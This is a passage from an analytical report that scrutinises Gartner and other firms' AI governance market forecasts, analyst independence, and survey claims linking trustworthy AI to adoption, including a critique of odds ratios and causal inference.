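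Other estimates are much larger. *AI Governance Software Spend Will See 30% CAGR From 2024 To 2030*, from Gartner's rival Forrester, puts the market at $15.8 billion in 2030, or 7% of all spending on AI software. Its public summary doesn't define the market exactly, but it describes tools for governing models, data, privacy and cybersecurity merging into one system. MarketsandMarkets' *AI Governance Market* (2025) forecasts $5.8 billion in 2029 and also counts data privacy tools and software for running AI models.

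Even figures credited to Gartner vary widely. Trustible (2026), a vendor, attributed to Gartner a forecast of growth from $65 million in 2024 to over $1.4 billion in 2030. Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner forecasts agentic AI will overtake chatbot spending by 2027* (2026) reports a broader Gartner category, "AI observability and governance", which includes tools for monitoring AI systems' behavior. The table compares the estimates for 2026. Those marked "about" assume steady growth between the published years.

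| What is counted | Source | 2026 | Last year forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI governance platforms | Gartner, as cited by Trustible | about $180 million | over $1.4 billion (2030) |
| AI governance platforms | Gartner, August 2026 | $275 million | $462 million (2027) |
| "AI governance" | Gartner, February 2026 | $492 million | over $1 billion (2030) |
| AI observability and governance | Gartner, as cited by Software Strategies Blog | $1.3 billion | $4.0 billion (2029) |
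| Governance platforms, privacy tools and tools for running models | MarketsandMarkets | about $1.9 billion | $5.8 billion (2029) |
| AI governance software, broadly defined | Forrester | about $5.5 billion | $15.8 billion (2030) |

Forrester's estimate for 2026 is about 20 times Gartner's August figure. The firms start from different market sizes, mostly because they count different things. Faster growth can't explain the gap, because Forrester expects only 30% a year. In its August release, Gartner treats governance platforms as one part of a $2.8 billion market for "securing AI". Calling that whole market "AI governance" would give a figure ten times as large from the same data.

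The market's unclear boundaries matter more to a buyer than its size, because two companies that plan to buy "AI governance" may be comparing quite different products.

### Incentives and independence

Vendors buy Gartner's advice and also license its reports to attract customers. IBM, for example, offers the full Magic Quadrant to anyone who fills in a form. Gartner says its research is independent, and vendors' announcements include its disclaimer that it endorses no product.

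The announcements often sound more certain than the disclaimer. Holistic AI called its position "an independent validation" of its platform. In *IBM is a Leader in the Gartner® AI Governance Platforms Magic Quadrant™*, Ashoori and Byrd (2026) called the first ranking a defining moment for the category. Companies outside the 13 also advertised the ranking, and CIO Influence published one such announcement, *LatticeFlow AI, recognized by Gartner® in the First-Ever Magic Quadrant™*.

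Trustible, which received only an honorable mention, said in its announcement that the ranking validated its approach. Its co-founder said in the same announcement that governance "isn't about monitoring models in production", although Gartner considers continuous monitoring critical. When Trustible (2026) reissued the announcement in July, it replaced "recognized" with "named", added "in our view" and dropped the market forecast. It gave no reason, but the changes bring the text closer to what Gartner had published.

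Gartner analysts Flewelling, Weaver and Black advise clients to use a Magic Quadrant to narrow their choices but not to base a decision on it alone.

NetScout, a vendor of network-monitoring software, challenged Gartner's independence by suing it in Connecticut over NetScout's placement in a 2014 Magic Quadrant. According to Hill's *NetScout sues Gartner over Magic Quadrant ratings*, NetScout alleged defamation and unfair trade practices and called Gartner's business model "pay-to-play". A judge let the case proceed in 2015, but the trial court ruled for Gartner in 2017. Gartner (2017) responded that without independence and objectivity "we wouldn't have a business".

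The Connecticut Supreme Court upheld the result in 2020. According to a case summary by Midpage, it held that all the statements NetScout challenged were opinions, which defamation law does not cover. It also found that NetScout had produced no credible evidence of a link between payments and rankings. Gartner (2020) said the case had affirmed the independence and objectivity of its research, which goes a little further than the ruling. NetScout's failure to prove favoritism counts in Gartner's favor, but a court that treats a ranking as opinion doesn't have to decide whether the ranking is accurate.

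Apart from any favoritism toward particular vendors, Gartner has a commercial interest in the growth of the whole category. Gartner and all of the vendors benefit if companies come to believe that they need an AI governance platform, whichever vendor ranks first.

Researchers have studied how firms like Gartner affect the markets they describe. *How Industry Analysts Shape the Digital Future*, by Pollock and Williams, draws on interviews and observation at Gartner and other firms to examine how analysts produce predictions, market categories and rankings, and how customers use them. In *Who's really shaping the digital future?*, Pollock (2016) argued that supply and demand are not the only forces shaping the digital economy, because companies also do what it takes to keep analysts "in the game". A reviewer for the London School of Economics recalled that people on university IT projects cited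 "Gartner" so often that he thought it was a colleague's name.

In AI governance, Gartner could exert such influence by naming a category and listing its required features. Vendors would then build those features and adopt the name, and buyers would include both in their requests for bids. The resulting sales would appear to confirm the forecast, so market growth is weak evidence that the platforms work.

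Some of this demand arose independently of Gartner. The EU AI Act gives companies a reason to keep records whatever analysts call the software, and Forrester was evaluating AI governance products in 2025, months before Gartner's Market Guide. But Forrester's selection of vendors was similarly circular. According to a summary by SpotlightAR, Forrester's criteria included how often its own clients mentioned a vendor and whether other vendors saw that vendor as a competitor.

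## The claim that trustworthy AI is adopted more

Gartner also claims that companies get more use and more value out of their AI when they make it transparent, secure and trustworthy. The best-known version of this claim is a prediction that such companies would see a 50% improvement by 2026.

### How a forecast became a finding

The prediction dates to at least October 2022, when Gartner presented ten technology trends for 2023 at a conference in Orlando. Metis Strategy's *Gartner’s Top 10 Strategic Tech Trends For 2023* (2022) recorded it that week. Gartner predicted that by 2026, companies that "operationalize" AI transparency, trust and security (build them into everyday work) would get a "50% result improvement" from their AI models in adoption, business goals and user acceptance.

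In its release on the trends, Gartner (2022) left out the 50% figure and cited a survey from the United States, Britain and Germany. Organizations that actively managed AI risk, privacy and security had moved more of their projects from trial to production, and those projects had achieved more business value. Gartner didn't report how large either difference was. The survey appears to be the one Gartner (2022) described in August, because both releases list the same countries and report that 41% of organizations had suffered an AI privacy breach or security incident. Its 699 respondents answered online between October and December 2021, and all worked at organizations that had deployed AI or intended to within three years.

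This survey is the closest thing to a public basis for the forecast, yet only 3% of the executives cited security and privacy as a top barrier to adopting AI. Transparency and trust cover more than security and privacy, but it is hard to see why removing a barrier that so few of them cited would raise adoption by half.

Gartner analyst Avivah Litan repeated the forecast in *What It Takes to Make AI Safe and Effective*, ahead of a May 2023 conference. Litan also stated the benefit more firmly, writing that IT leaders who invest in AI TRiSM, Gartner's framework for controls on AI, "will achieve improved AI outcomes". Gartner (2023) opened a 27 September 2023 release for chief information security officers with the forecast. The release shortened "50% result improvement" to "50% improvement" and kept the 2026 deadline, although a year had passed.

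The press then presented the prediction as a finding. Knowles (2023) reported the forecast accurately, but the headline, *Gartner finds security leaders need to champion AI TRiSM*, made it sound like a result. IT Pro's *Gartner urges CISOs to adopt new forms of trust and risk management* went further, reporting that Gartner had "found" that firms could reap "up to a 50% advantage". Gartner had not measured any such advantage, and the forecast was for a year still more than two years away. "Up to" also changed the claim, since any gain from zero to 50% would satisfy it.

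Gartner (2025) added to the confusion in February 2025 by predicting that by 2026 enterprises applying AI TRiSM controls would consume at least 50% less inaccurate or illegitimate information. This forecast shares its framework, percentage and year with the older prediction, but the predicted outcome is different.

### Fifty percent of what?

The release doesn't specify whether the 50% improvement in adoption is relative or in percentage points. If a company gives its CV-ranking software to 100 recruiters and 40 of them use it, a relative improvement of 50% would raise that to 60 users, while an increase of 50 percentage points would raise it to 90.

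The claim also doesn't specify whether to compare a company with its own past or with companies that lack the controls. Gartner (2026) reported in March that the share of organizations deploying AI had doubled, from two in five in 2024 to four in five, so even a company with no controls might easily show an increase of more than 50% over its own past.

Gartner also combines three outcomes into one number without saying whether it means an average or a gain on each. If use rose by 80%, acceptance by 40% and progress towards business goals by 30%, the average would be 50%, but two of the three outcomes would have risen by less than that. Adoption and user acceptance also overlap, and business goals could be anything from faster hiring to higher sales. Gartner sets no threshold for "operationalizing" trust either, so a company with a written AI policy and an annual training course might qualify.

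With 2026 nearly over, Gartner doesn't appear to have published a score for the prediction, though its clients may have seen one. The closest relevant figure comes from its November conference in Barcelona. Martins (2026), in *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI to balance value*, reported Gartner data showing that only one in five AI projects succeeds, the same as a year earlier. The forecast concerned only companies with the right controls, so this doesn't refute it. But if those controls were spreading and had roughly the predicted effect, one might expect the overall rate to have risen a little, unless companies were also attempting harder projects.

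### Fewer incidents and lower costs

In October 2024 Gartner predicted that by 2028 organizations with comprehensive AI governance platforms would have 40% fewer "AI-related ethical incidents" than organizations without them. This forecast is better than the 50% one because it has a comparison group and a single outcome.

The prediction of 40% fewer ethical incidents would still be hard to check, because Gartner doesn't define an ethical incident and a platform changes how many incidents a company notices. Suppose a company without a platform has 20 incidents in a year and notices three, while a similar company with a platform has 12 and notices ten. The platform would have had the predicted effect, but the second company would have recorded more than three times as many incidents.

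The claim about costs is less specific. In February 2026 Gartner projected that effective governance technologies "could reduce regulatory expenses by 20%". It didn't say when this would happen, or whether those expenses include fines or the price of the software.

Gartner presumably meant 20% of a larger total than the doubtful $1 billion compliance forecast in the same release. Cutting 20% from that $1 billion would save companies about $200 million, far less than Gartner expected them to spend on AI governance.

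### The survey of 360 IT leaders

The figures Gartner now uses most to link governance with value come from a survey of 360 people in May and June 2025. Respondents worked at organizations with at least 250 full-time employees in North America, Europe and Asia/Pacific, across every industry except IT software. Gartner (2025) published the results on 4 November, stating in the headline that regular assessments of AI systems "triple the likelihood" of high value from generative AI.

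Three other releases seem to draw on the same survey. Gartner (2025) had already described 360 IT application leaders from the same months and regions, at organizations of the same minimum size. Gartner's October finding about low confidence in security and governance came from 360 IT leaders surveyed in those two months. The February 2026 release cites "360 organizations" from the second quarter of 2025. Gartner doesn't say that these are one survey, but four separate surveys are unlikely to have so much in common.

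| Practice or condition | Reported outcome | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Deploying an AI governance platform | High effectiveness in AI governance | 3.4 |
| Expanding generative AI beyond low-risk and trusted users | Higher value from generative AI | 3.3 |
| Regular audits and assessments | High value from generative AI | Over 3 |
| Agreement between IT, business users and leadership on what AI is for | Significant value from generative AI tools | Over 3 |
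| Guidance tailored to users' roles | Higher value from generative AI | 2 |
| Investing in third-party governance products | Higher value from generative AI | 1.9 |
| Ethics training | Higher value from generative AI | 1.7 |

The 3.4 figure for platforms is the most useful to a vendor, but it concerns effective governance, not business value or adoption. The closest figure for business value is the 1.9 for third-party products, slightly below the figure for role-based guidance. A company could write that guidance without buying any software.

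Gartner says the ratios show how many times "more likely" a company is to succeed. A copy of the November release on SMEStreet, a business news site, preserves a chart caption that labels them "Odds Ratios", which compare odds rather than probabilities. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A 50% chance has odds of 1 and a 75% chance has odds of 3, so going from 50% to 75% triples the odds but makes the event only 1.5 times as likely.

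The releases don't include the underlying percentages, so many values are possible for the real difference. The table shows what a ratio of 3 would imply under each reading.

| Share reporting high value without the practice | Share with the practice, if three times as likely | Share with the practice, if the odds are three times as high |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30% | 25% |
| 20% | 60% | 43% |
| 30% | 90% | 56% |
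| 50% | Impossible | 75% |

Gartner doesn't say whether the 3.4 figure for platforms is a ratio of likelihoods or an odds ratio. If it is a ratio of likelihoods, at most 29% of organizations without a platform can have highly effective governance, because 3.4 times any higher share would exceed 100%. If it is an odds ratio, as the related figures are, that limit doesn't apply, and the shares could be, for example, 50% without a platform and 77% with one. That gap would still be substantial, but a buyer who reads "3.4 times more likely" will probably imagine a much bigger one.

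### Why the ratios don't establish a cause

For each organization, the survey relied on the opinion of one IT leader, who reported both the practices and the results. Someone who has set up regular audits or persuaded a finance chief to pay for a platform has a reason to believe that they worked. The 3.4 figure is especially vulnerable to this bias because it comes close to being a measure of whether buyers of governance software think their own governance is good.

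Cause could also run in the opposite direction, most clearly for the 3.3 ratio for wider rollout. A company usually tries an AI assistant on a small group and expands it if the trial goes well, so success would lead to wider rollout even if expanding had no effect on success. Gartner recommends expanding "safely", but the ratio would look much the same if companies were just dropping the assistants that failed. This is less of a problem for governance products, though a company that is already making money from AI can more easily afford them.

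Well-run companies may also be better both at auditing AI and at getting value from it. Only 14% of the IT leaders, or about 50 people, strongly agreed that IT, business users and leadership were aligned on the problems AI would solve. That group was over three times more likely to report significant value, about the same ratio as for regular audits. If the aligned companies were also the ones running audits, both results may reflect the same advantage. The releases don't mention any adjustment for this.

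Gartner has also attributed similar success to different habits. In September 2026, Gartner (2026) reported on 1,303 respondents whose organizations had annual revenue of at least $50 million. Its "high performers" had positive returns on 81% of their AI initiatives. Gartner defined them as companies that constantly track returns, manage AI as a portfolio, and reallocate or stop projects that underperform. Transparency and trust are not part of the definition. Stopping weak projects can also raise the percentage of projects with positive returns without improving the remaining ones.

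IDM's *Poor AI Outcomes Tied to Weak Data Governance, Gartner* adds data maturity to the possible causes, reporting that organizations with the most mature data and analytics capabilities achieve up to 65% greater business outcomes. Audits, agreement on goals, financial tracking and good data may all help. They may also all be signs of competent management, and surveys that cover only one or two of them at a time can't separate the two explanations.

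The Gartner analyst Kjell Carlsson said the benefit of governance "depends on the specific governance practice", because some practices only reduce risk and support legal compliance. This is more careful than the 2022 prediction that anyone who put transparency, trust and security into practice would see the improvement. But Gartner's public list includes only practices that did well and doesn't give the number tested, which matters because the more practices a survey tests, the more of them will look valuable by chance.

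### Maturity and trust

In the fourth quarter of 2024, Gartner (2025) ran a separate survey that dealt with trust more directly. Gartner questioned 432 people at organizations in the United States, Britain, France, Germany, India and Japan, and used seven questions to score each organization's AI maturity from 1 to 5. High-maturity organizations averaged 4.2 to 4.5, and low-maturity ones averaged 1.6 to 2.2.

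Leaders at 45% of the high-maturity organizations said their AI projects stay in production for three years or more, compared with 20% at low-maturity ones. High-maturity organizations were thus 2.25 times as likely to report this, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 3.3. Unlike the release about audits, this one gives the percentages, so readers can see the size of the difference.

How long a company has used AI may explain much of the link between maturity and project lifetime. A project that had run for three years by late 2024 must have started by late 2021, about a year before ChatGPT came out. A company that began using AI in 2023 could not have had such a project, however trustworthy its systems were, and would probably have scored low on maturity too. Some respondents may have given expected lifetimes for newer projects, which would weaken this objection but make the answers less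 reliable.

In 57% of high-maturity organizations in the survey, business units trusted new AI tools and were ready to use them, compared with 14% of low-maturity organizations. The analyst Birgi Tamersoy concluded that building trust "fundamentally drives adoption". The survey can't establish that, partly because it combines trust and readiness to use AI in one measure, and someone who is ready to use a tool is already close to adopting it. Adoption could also lead to trust, if employees come to trust AI after using systems that work.

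### The case for a causal link

Still, trust probably has some effect on adoption. A recruiter who discovers that the software has confidently ranked an unqualified applicant first may stop using it, even if most of its rankings are good. In *How to Translate Predictive AI Performance Metrics Into AI Reliability Narratives*, Hassanlou (2026) says the core risk to adoption is that models "fail convincingly" and people lose trust in them. A regular assessment could catch the error before the recruiter does. It could also give a cautious legal department the evidence it needs to approve the software.

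The 2025 survey partly supports this claim. Only 15% of the IT leaders were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents, and Gartner names distrust of vendors' security, governance and protection against hallucinations (false output) as a barrier. Just 19% had high or complete trust in their vendor's protection against hallucinations. These are stated opinions rather than observed decisions, but the respondents help decide whether their companies adopt AI. Better controls would therefore plausibly lead to more adoption, at least of agents that act without supervision.

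Experiments offer better evidence about cause because researchers can randomly assign people to different conditions. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018) found that people were considerably more likely to use an imperfect forecasting algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. This supports giving users one kind of control, the ability to overrule the system.

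The evidence on transparency is less favorable. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021), people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who could see how a simple model worked did not follow its predictions significantly more closely than those who used a less transparent one. They were also worse at noticing its large mistakes, perhaps because the extra information distracted them.

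Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, found across 13 experiments that people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not. They measured trust in the person or organization using AI, while Gartner's forecast is about whether users accept an AI system. The two could move in opposite directions. For example, a recruiter might use CV-ranking software more after seeing how it works, while applicants trust the company less after learning that it uses such software. Gartner groups "transparency, trust and security" together, but these experiments suggest that a company can't count on transparency to produce trust.

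### Risk, value and agents in late 2026

Gartner's most recent findings fit poorly with the idea that companies need trustworthy AI before they adopt it. *AI risk is rising faster than AI value* (Gibson, 2026) reports a second-quarter Gartner survey of over 2,000 technology executives, in which 71% of organizations expected to deploy AI agents within 12 months but only 21% had governance in place for them. At least half of the organizations were therefore planning to deploy agents while they still lacked governance for them. Some may have added it before deployment, but its absence had not stopped them from making plans.

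The same article reports that 58% of leaders in another survey saw some positive value from AI, while IT leaders told Gartner that risk was growing faster than value. Only 25% of the IT leaders in a third survey aligned technology risk with business risk. Gartner proposes an "AI Central Bank", a shared system for overseeing AI decisions across a company. The analyst Daryl Plummer said it would promote safety but "will not drive value", because only people can do that. A year earlier, Gartner had told companies to adopt governance practices to boost value. The two positions are compatible if governance adds value only by giving people the confidence to use AI well, but Plummer claims much less for governance.

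Martins reported that Plummer, speaking at the Barcelona conference, compared controls to a car's brakes, which let the car go fast safely. Plummer's examples included stricter data policies and limits on access to models. Those limits could reduce adoption in the short term, which may be the right result for a risky system.

Later in November, Davison (2026), in *Weak AI governance will lead to business-critical service disruptions*, reported a survey of 298 leaders of IT infrastructure and operations in the United States and Britain. In the past 12 months, 95% of their organizations had faced at least one incident related to AI agents. Of the leaders, 57% called their governance weak, and only 15% had automatic circuit breakers to stop an out-of-control agent. Yet 70% believed their agents operated within safe boundaries, so at least 27% believed this while calling their governance weak.

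Incidents were almost as common among organizations that did not call their governance weak, so these figures don't show that weak governance caused them. At least 88% of that group, which made up 43% of organizations, had an incident, even if the group included every organization that avoided one. Better governance may have made incidents rarer or less serious, but counting organizations with "at least one" incident can't measure that.

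Gartner later predicted that without strong governance, 40% of infrastructure and operations organizations scaling AI will suffer a business-critical disruption by 2028. It gave no figure for organizations with strong governance, so the forecast doesn't show how much governance would reduce that risk.
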